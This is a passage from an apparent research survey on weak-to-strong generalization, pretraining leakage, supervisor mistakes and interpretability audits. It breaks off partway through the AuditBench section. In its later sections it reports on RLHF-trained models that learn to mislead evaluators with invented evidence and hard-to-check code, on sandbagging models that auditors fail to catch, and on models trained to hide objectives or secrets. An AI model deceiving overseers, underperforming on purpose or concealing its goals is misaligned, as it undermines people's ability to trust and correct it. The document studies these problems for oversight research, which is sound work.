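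If the conjecture is right, leakage can change which method performs best. Suppose prompting gets 80% on a task that people have written about and fine-tuning on weak labels gets 76%. On an equally difficult task that relies on latent knowledge, prompting might fall to 60% and fine-tuning to 68%. A researcher who had tested the methods only on the first task would choose the wrong one for the second.

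We can extend the same reasoning to other methods, though the predictions are just as speculative. Unsupervised methods may depend on leakage even more than prompting does. They have no labels showing which concept the user wants, and Canavan and colleagues found that most of them pick out whatever feature is most salient to the model. Human writing is full of people calling answers right or wrong, which probably makes human ideas of correctness salient. ICM also scores its labels by prompting the model, so it should share any advantage prompting has.

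A probe trained on labels uses the model's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model predicting the answer in a text, and its performance should drop less than prompting's when there is no leakage. But a linear probe works only if the model represents the concept in a simple way, and training on many people's judgments may be what produces such a representation. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels, so it also needs the concept to be salient, and its performance would probably drop more.

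Human-written pretraining data could make debate look either more or less useful than it would be on superhuman questions. Debaters can reuse explanations that people have already written in terms a judge can follow, whereas on a superhuman question a debater might be able to give the answer but no argument for it that a person could check. But the judge was probably trained on text about the subject too, which raises its unaided score and leaves debate less to add. Leakage therefore probably inflates a judge's accuracy after debate, but not necessarily debate's lead over direct answering.

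### Indirect evidence on prompting and fine-tuning

The closest evidence on the prompting conjecture comes from research on benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have only been pretrained. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, shrank the newer models' lead to about half a point on both tests.

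Their explanation is that developers had started to include more material resembling the tests in pretraining. To check this, they trained some of the older models on such material. These models then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the other older models, but the gap almost disappeared after both groups received further fine-tuning.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the pattern. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well in the usual format, where the model's answer is the option it rates most likely to continue the text. When the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice, the newer models did better than the older ones.

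For example, suppose an older and a newer model both score 60% on GSM8K after fine-tuning. If the newer model scores 55% with prompting and the older one scores 19 points lower, at 36%, then prompting trails fine-tuning by 5 points on the newer model and 24 on the older one, although the two models may be equally capable.

This supports the conjecture only indirectly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned on correct labels, and used so many that the training may have taught the models new skills as well as eliciting existing ones. A weak supervisor's labels might not have closed the gap. Much of the advantage on MMLU also seems to come from practice with a format, which is only one part of leakage.

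Li and Flanigan had found a similar pattern in 12 models from the GPT-3 era. On classification datasets with no possibility of task contamination, prompting rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Newer datasets didn't seem harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models showed no trend with release date (R² = 0.001). But the fine-tuned models weren't the ones Li and Flanigan prompted, and they too had learned from correct labels.

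*Amuro and Char* (2024) compares fine-tuning at different stages of pretraining. Fine-tuning didn't help on datasets where the model had already improved during pretraining, but it helped a lot on those the model had never learned. We would expect this if prompting already elicits most of what a model learned during pretraining.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) shows that contamination can make useful fine-tuning look harmful. The experiments used small models whose pretraining data contained varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Fine-tuning on separate training problems reduced the models' loss on the test, meaning they predicted the solutions better, when there were fewer than ten copies, but increased it when there were more than ten, because the models forgot solutions they had memorised. On altered problems the models had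 never seen, fine-tuning still helped in 14 of 17 conditions.

Researchers can't easily estimate the effect of leakage by measuring how closely the pretraining text resembles a task. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested several such measures. They correlated with accuracy on multilingual datasets but not on the other benchmarks, and often didn't correlate with one another.

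### A student that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment designed to avoid leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained linear probes on the models' internal representations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the probes on another 10,000.

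| Student | AlexNet alone | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, so weak labels can elicit distinctions that a model has learned without seeing people make them. Leakage therefore can't be the only reason weak-to-strong training works. The PGR is also similar to that of plain fine-tuning on the language tasks, although the two settings differ too much for a close comparison.

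Image classification is still a limited analogy. ImageNet's categories, such as dog breeds, differ in visible shape and texture, and a model trained on images is likely to represent those differences. A model's activations may not represent whether a program is safe nearly as clearly. People can also name most of the objects in these photographs, so the knowledge isn't superhuman. And the experiment can't show whether leakage changes how methods rank, because nobody can prompt a DINO model or have it debate.

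*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how much pretraining a language model needs before it can outperform its supervisor. The study used 154 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models with about a billion parameters, which labelled pairs of chatbot replies by how helpful or harmless they were. Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Later checkpoints outperformed the supervisor, and their accuracy then levelled off.

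The accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint predicted success well, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This suggests that weak labels work once the model represents the concept in a simple way. But later checkpoints have also been trained on more text of every kind, including text in which people judge what is helpful or harmful. To isolate leakage, researchers would need two models trained on equal amounts of text, with such judgments in only one model's data.

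### Poems about the sun and the gender of bloggers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM on a preference that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. When the researchers prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which poem was better, without giving the criterion, ICM did no better than guessing.

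The task was designed to be impossible, and it provides little evidence about latent knowledge. The model could easily identify which poem mentioned the sun, but had no way to infer that this was what mattered. It could have learned this from a few labelled pairs, and even a weak supervisor's labels might have been enough. The engineer's problem is different because they can say exactly what they want to know but can't check the answer.

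In another test, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five experienced readers and writers tried the same task and were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. The model reached 79.7% when fine-tuned on ICM's labels, 80.5% with correct labels and 77.0% with GPT-4o's labels. With 100 pairs, the human score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between the model and the human readers. But a specialist in identifying authors might do better than these readers.

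ICM thus elicited a skill that exceeded the human baseline, without using human labels. But the test still has leakage, because the web contains a vast amount of writing whose authors give their name or mention their gender. A model can learn how style relates to gender from these examples, which include the answer. People have access to the same kind of evidence but can't absorb nearly as much of it, so a task can be superhuman even when its answers are in the pretraining data.

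### How could researchers remove leakage?

A testbed without leakage needs a model that has a skill but hasn't read about people using it, and answers that the experimenter can score. Such a testbed is hard to build because removing the relevant text often removes the skill too.

The simplest step is to use questions written after the model's training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) does this for part of its evaluation. Its method trains a model on one labelled example, then has it answer each test question several times and rewards the most common answer. Apart from that one example, this is unsupervised elicitation. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten the original by an average of 27 points. Applying the method to all of these models nearly eliminated the lead.

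Some of this may be memorisation, since one of Wang and Heckel's benchmarks was MATH-500, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* had examined for contamination in Qwen. They checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, but both halves could have been in Qwen's pretraining data. The average lead across their benchmarks was small. They also used the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition that took place after Qwen2.5-Math came out, so its answers can't have been memorised. But leakage is still possible, because new AIME problems resemble decades of old ones that people have discussed at length.

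Unpublished material has the same limitation. Wang and Heckel also tested models on diagnosing patients from hospital records. Prompted base models did badly, but after training with the new method they were about as accurate as doctors. This fits the conjecture that prompting works less well on unfamiliar tasks. The cases may have been new to the models, but the medical knowledge they required is in medical textbooks.

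Developers can also filter the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models pretrained without text on certain areas of biology, to keep them from learning dangerous information. These models did badly on a test of that information, but perhaps only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, and concluded that the models most likely did lack the knowledge. This is good for safety, but it would make the models unsuitable for testing elicitation methods, which can only recover knowledge a model already has.

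A more selective filter might work better. For example, developers could keep detailed descriptions of animals but delete every statement about which species are related. Fine-tuning on correct labels would test whether the model could still work out the relationships. If it could, researchers would have a strong ceiling for a skill that no one demonstrates in the pretraining data.

Another option is to pretrain only on old text. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), a model called Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie*, its developers' account, describes giving Python problems to several such models and to models with the same architecture trained on modern text. The developers included randomly chosen Python functions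 in the prompts as examples and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. One old-text model correctly wrote the decoder for a simple cipher.

Python didn't exist in 1930, so the old-text models can't have read any. However, the examples in the prompt taught them at least part of the skill, and the score depended on someone checking up to 100 attempts. The pairs would be more useful for comparing elicitation methods. Researchers could run prompting, probes and weak-to-strong training on both models in a pair and see whether the ranking of the methods changes. They would need tasks on which both models have similar ceilings, since the models differ in much more than leakage.

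Fine-tuning could also bring modern knowledge back in. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model whose knowledge stops in 1913. To keep modern knowledge out when training it to follow instructions, the team allowed only responses that used vocabulary from their historical sources. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether the cutoff holds.

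None of these studies compares the same elicitation methods with and without leakage, so they don't show whether leakage changes how the methods rank. Skills learned by reinforcement learning may offer the cleanest test. Researchers could invent a board game, so that no human commentary on it exists, and train a model to play it through self-play. An early version of the model could supply weak labels for positions, and a search program could supply the correct answers. They could then give a second model the same training plus a large collection of expert commentary on the game, and run every method on both models. If prompting did better relative to the other methods on the second model, that would be direct evidence for the conjecture.

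A model rewarded for winning games gets feedback closely related to whether a position is good, so asking it who is ahead would nearly repeat its training. A question about something the reward never scored directly, such as which piece a player could lose with the least harm to their position, would be a better test of latent knowledge.

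## Do weak models make the mistakes that human supervisors would make?

A model trained on human writing can learn that Napoleon was of about average height, and also that many people believe he was unusually short. If people label its training data, it can score well by predicting their answers, including their mistakes. A small model's mistakes are harder to predict. GPT-2 might reject a true statement because of an odd phrase, and almost nobody has written about which phrases cause this error.

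Burns and colleagues list this problem, imitation saliency, and pretraining leakage as the main ways in which their testbed differs from the real problem. Their strong models had learned from human text but had not been trained to predict a smaller model's answers. They may therefore copy their supervisor less than they would copy a person, which would make weak-to-strong training look better than it is.

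### How much do students copy small models?

Fine-tuning on weak labels trains the student to copy them. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues used limited data and made few passes through it, so a student could learn the task before it learned to copy the weak labels' mistakes.

They measured copying by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. A student that is always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-no questions, and the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Agreement is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 84.5%. The student's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5%, which is higher than the supervisor's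 70% even though the student copies most of the supervisor's mistakes.

With plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they were copying some mistakes. This happened on language tasks, chess and chatbot preferences. The confidence loss, which also rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of the settings where this loss worked best, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had trained on.

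Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. More capable models may be less inclined to copy in general, which would be encouraging, or small models' mistakes may just be hard for large models to predict. Burns and colleagues point to similar results from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and often fits them surprisingly badly. With human supervisors the trend could reverse, because larger models are better at predicting what people will say.

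Copying also increased during training. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to new questions, rather than memorising individual labels.

This explains why true-label early stopping, which uses the correct labels to stop training at the peak, raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks. It also did 10 points better than stopping according to the weak labels, and it added about 5 points on chatbot preferences. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The stopping point mattered less with the confidence loss. When the gap between the models was large, choosing when to stop with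 correct labels instead of weak ones added 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### The same number of mistakes, but different kinds

Burns and colleagues also ran tests in which they controlled the supervisor's mistakes. In one, they recorded a model's activations on science questions from SciQ and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor's probe used only some of the activations, while the student's used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student did little better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was correct.

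They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it filtered out the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

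Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels on any kind of question are still correct, and a student with enough data can learn the right answers. But if the supervisor always gets a certain kind of chemistry question wrong, the student has no correct labels to learn from on those questions, and more data only reinforces the error.

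In a further test with whole language models, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the weak model's error rate. Each set had wrong labels on a different group of examples: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. The results varied widely. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest examples were mislabeled, students learned the pattern quickly and overfitted much sooner than with a real weak model. A testbed can therefore match the accuracy of human supervisors and still give a misleading PGR.

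The most extreme test made copying trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer as an opinion and asked the student for its own. Average PGR almost disappeared:

| | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss still had the higher average and did reasonably well on several tasks. But its lead over plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.6 to 0.044, which is smaller than the uncertainty in its own score.

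This probably happened because the confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already predicts. That helps if the student's early predictions come from its own knowledge. But when the weak label is in the prompt, the student can quickly learn to repeat it, while the weight on its own predictions is still rising from zero. Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student has learned to say "yes". With a weight of 0.75 on the student's prediction, the training target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.925, so the confidence loss pushes the student towards the mistake harder than the weak label alone would.

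The test exaggerates the danger, since a real student would have to predict its supervisor's answer and would sometimes get it wrong. Still, most of the confidence loss's advantage depends on mistakes being hard to copy. This hardly matters for the choice between these two methods, because the confidence loss did no worse on average even in the extreme case. It matters more for comparisons with methods that don't use weak labels. For example, an unsupervised method with a PGR of 0.5 on the same tasks would lose to the confidence loss at 0.8, but would win if human mistakes were so easy to copy that the confidence loss's PGR fell to 0.4.

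The unsupervised method's score might also fall, because human opinions can be more salient to a model than the truth. Researchers could study this by making copying gradually easier, for example by putting the weak label in only some of the prompts, and recording where the ranking of the methods changes.

### When should a strong student learn the mistakes?

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that connects a student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth:

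student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, and the error between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The student can reach only the points in a certain region, which includes the truth, and training moves it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

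The convexity condition holds when fine-tuning changes only a model's last linear layer. The student's improvement was close to the misfit in experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules. Charikar and colleagues also used the result to choose among eight students, each trained by a different supervisor. On one molecular dataset, the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit (0.897) also had the lowest true error (1.071). Its true error was above 0.897 because limited data and imperfect representations add terms that the simple formula leaves out.

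If the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly and has enough data to do so, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. A more flexible student can therefore do better or worse, because it may be able to represent the truth more accurately but also more of the supervisor's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes, so the harmful effect seems to have been weak. It could be stronger for a model that already represents the mistakes people make.

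Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover classification, which most of these testbeds use. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived error bounds for classification and concluded that too much optimization on weak labels can make a student worse. They also extended the misfit result to KL divergence, another measure of error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a different framework, in which the weak labels are biased and training on them doesn't lead the student to the true function even with unlimited data.

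*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that supervisors with equally large errors can produce students with very different errors. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, because training then filters that part out. It can do worse than its supervisors because, unlike the student in Charikar and colleagues' ideal case, it can't represent the correct answers perfectly either.

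If this carries over to language models, a person and a small model with the same accuracy could have opposite effects on the same student. Researchers couldn't always tell from the labels alone whether a supervisor would help or harm the student. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisor gives the same labels and the student learns the same predictions. The correct answers differ, so training reduces the student's error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Researchers therefore need some correct labels to choose between supervisors, but the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. These results are for linear students and squared error, so they are only a rough guide to fine-tuning a large model.

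### Human mistakes have patterns that models can learn

Research on ordinary data labelling suggests that human mistakes are closer to harmful, systematic errors than to random ones. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), human label errors correlate with the text being labelled, so models may learn them in training. For example, an annotator who misunderstood an instruction will mislabel the same sort of text every time.

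Human errors are also harder to detect than random ones. After training, the model assigns much lower probability to randomly flipped labels than to correct ones, but the probabilities it assigns to human errors overlap considerably with those of correct labels. A method that discards low-probability labels may therefore do well on a testbed with random mistakes and badly on one with human mistakes.

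*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real and simulated errors in the task of finding and classifying names in text. Real errors were much harder for models to cope with. The real errors came from language models and automatic tools as well as from experts and crowdworkers, so the overall result mainly shows that simulated errors are a poor substitute for both human and machine errors, and doesn't show that a small model is a poor substitute for a person.

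To compare weak models' mistakes with those of human supervisors, researchers need both kinds of error on the same examples. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes TRIVIA+, a dataset with both. Its examples have correct labels, labels from a language model acting as judge, two sets of labels with errors based on disagreements between human annotators, and one set with random errors. Researchers could train the same strong model on each set and measure how many of the errors it copies.

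These annotators were mostly capable of doing the task, and their mistakes were slips or misunderstandings. A supervisor who lacks the skill to do the task may make different mistakes, such as relying on whatever looks like good evidence, which can include the model's own answer.

### Supervisors who have seen the model's answer

The small supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments label each question without seeing the student's answer. Human evaluators often do see it, and it affects their judgment. In the experiment with 192 people in *Confirmation bias*, participants who had talked to the model were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model itself. They could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the conversation made even wrong answers more convincing. On average, it multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's first answer by about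 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

In the online research experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. All of them saw the model's answer, and half also received its suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. Another ten people did the research without seeing any answer from the model and also scored 73%. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that seeing the model's answer did little to improve accuracy.

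Human supervisors' trust in the student model matters for training because it leads them to make mistakes in the same places as the student. If the student is wrong on 25% of questions and supervisors accept 60% of its wrong answers, then 15% of all labels confirm a mistake the student already makes. A small model that labels the questions independently will also share some of the student's mistakes, but not because the student persuaded it.

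Human mistakes can also change during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output:

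| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded by a simulated human check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but they had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. In one example, the program from the model after RLHF passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its failure was easier to notice.

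Nobody had told these models to mislead people. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. A fixed set of weak labels can't reproduce this problem, because the labels don't change in response to what the student learns. Researchers would need to have the supervisor judge new outputs throughout training, as in the experiments that trained models with debate, and check that it is misled by the same outputs that mislead people.

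For the programming task, Wen, Zhong and colleagues checked their stand-in for human judgment. People in a pilot study usually judged a program by writing a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as different people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The program's actual correctness correlated with human judgments at only 0.49. Researchers could check a small language model in the same way before using it to represent a human supervisor.

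### Do models share each other's mistakes?

Supervisors and students in these testbeds are both language models, often with similar training data, so their mistakes may overlap more than a person's and a model's would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of this overlap, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-no questions would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

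Students gained more from weak-to-strong training when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions where the supervisor was wrong but the strong model would have been right after training on correct labels. Since these were yes-no questions, the students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. When only the supervisor was right, the students were correct 42.2% of the time. They had been trained with the confidence loss, which puts less pressure on students to copy the supervisor than plain fine-tuning does.

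If a strong model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with a small model's, current testbeds may be too pessimistic. This would work in the opposite direction to imitation saliency, but both effects can occur together, because a model can predict a mistake that it wouldn't make itself. For example, a model that gets Napoleon's height right can learn from people about subjects where they are right and it is wrong, and still learn to repeat their mistake about his height.

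Models may increasingly share the same mistakes, since among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Model judges also favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A model's verdict on a debate between models from its own family may therefore be a poor guide to the verdict people would reach.

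None of these experiments compared the language models' mistakes with people's. The paper mentions earlier research on image classifiers, which found early signs that models trained on more data make more human-like mistakes. If language models follow the same trend, a larger stand-in might resemble a human supervisor more closely than GPT-2 does, but the gap in ability between it and the student would be smaller.

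### The missing test with human supervisors

Weak-to-strong experiments with human supervisors, such as the schoolchildren that Burns and colleagues suggested, are still hard to find. The closest results leave out part of the comparison. For example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that human labels and GPT-4o's labels worked about equally well in tests on Alpaca. But GPT-4o was not a weak supervisor, and supervisors can make different mistakes even when their labels lead to equal scores.

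In a more encouraging case, chess models became better than the players whose games they had learned from, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* cites as an example of the benefits of diversity. Different players make different blunders, so many of these may cancel out, but a misconception that most supervisors share would not.

A direct test would need questions that experts can answer but the human supervisors often can't. The supervisors would label the training questions, and so would a small model chosen to match their accuracy. Researchers could then train the same strong model on each set of labels, with plain fine-tuning and with the confidence loss, and include an unsupervised method for comparison. If the strong model copied more of the human supervisors' mistakes than the small model's, that would confirm the worry about imitation saliency. If the methods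 also ranked differently with the two sets of labels, results from small models would be a poor basis for choosing between methods.

Adults answering questions outside their expertise might be better supervisors for this purpose than eight-year-olds, whose mistakes may be poor evidence of the mistakes a professional engineer would make. Half of the adults could label the questions before seeing the strong model's answers and half afterwards, to separate mistakes due to ignorance from those due to trusting the model.

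## How does interpretability compare with prompting on models with planted behaviours?

Most interpretability methods don't learn from a supervisor's labels, so they have less opportunity to copy a supervisor's mistakes. But they are harder to score. If a tool suggests that a model favours one country in policy discussions, researchers have no answer key for the model's internals to check this against. They therefore usually rely on audits, in which an auditor looks for a behaviour or secret that someone has planted in a model, known as a model organism.

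Audits also let researchers compare interpretability and prompting directly, because the same auditor can try both. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights.

### The main tools

Four white-box tools appear in most of these experiments:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a small number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, such as AI regulation.
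- The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns activations into predicted words, and applies it to an earlier layer. It can reveal a word that the model considers but doesn't output.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is running, for instance to make it more honest. The auditor then reads the altered replies.

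Besides ordinary chat, an auditor using black-box techniques might write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages, or have it continue a plain text. A model that has learned to hide something when it replies as an assistant may be more likely to reveal it in these other situations.

### Auditing games

The best-known model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). It behaves in ways meant to score highly with reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The first stage used documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught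 it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* uses AI agents instead. An agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won 13% of its games. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42%. Interpretability and the data search were the most important tools.

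The SAE may have been an indirect way of searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's training data, which included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with this tool could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of its training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text gave no reliable benefit. The autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model organism, so it had already learned from the invented documents, but a developer auditing its own model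 could also start from a copy. When agents could search only the pretraining data, where the documents were, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours on prompting, reading transcripts and using probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three benign ones.

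Probes did better than the black-box methods, but the models' unusual behaviours caused false positives. In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it didn't reliably identify which models were sandbagging.

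Anthropic had more success with models that weren't trained to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box methods more systematically. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, saw a prompt, the reply and the output of one technique, and had to guess the secret. The table shows the results when the prompts asked about the secret directly.

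| Secret | Auditor's task | Best black-box methods | White-box methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that the model gives hints about | Name the word in one guess | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| A coded instruction in the prompt | Describe it in up to five guesses | Over 90% success | Better than no tool, but worse than black-box |
| The user's gender | Choose between two answers | Over 90% success | Better than no tool, but worse than black-box |

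The best black-box methods made the model continue a text the auditor had begun. They did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Combining them with other techniques, such as asking for the word in another language, improved the results.

White-box tools had a disadvantage with direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, leaving little trace of it in the activations. They helped more with ordinary requests, which the model could answer only by using the secret. Cywiński and colleagues also took the same readings from the original models, before training on the secrets. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mostly from the planted secret.

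An earlier draft of the paper was more favourable to interpretability. Its training sets had only 300 conversations for the secret word and 500 examples for the user's gender, with no unrelated chat. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and, as Cywiński and colleagues later reported, made white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat.

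### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on one or two model organisms, so they built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as giving Anthropic employees nothing but positive feedback, appear only in particular circumstances.

They made four versions of each behaviour, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess:

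- To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it.
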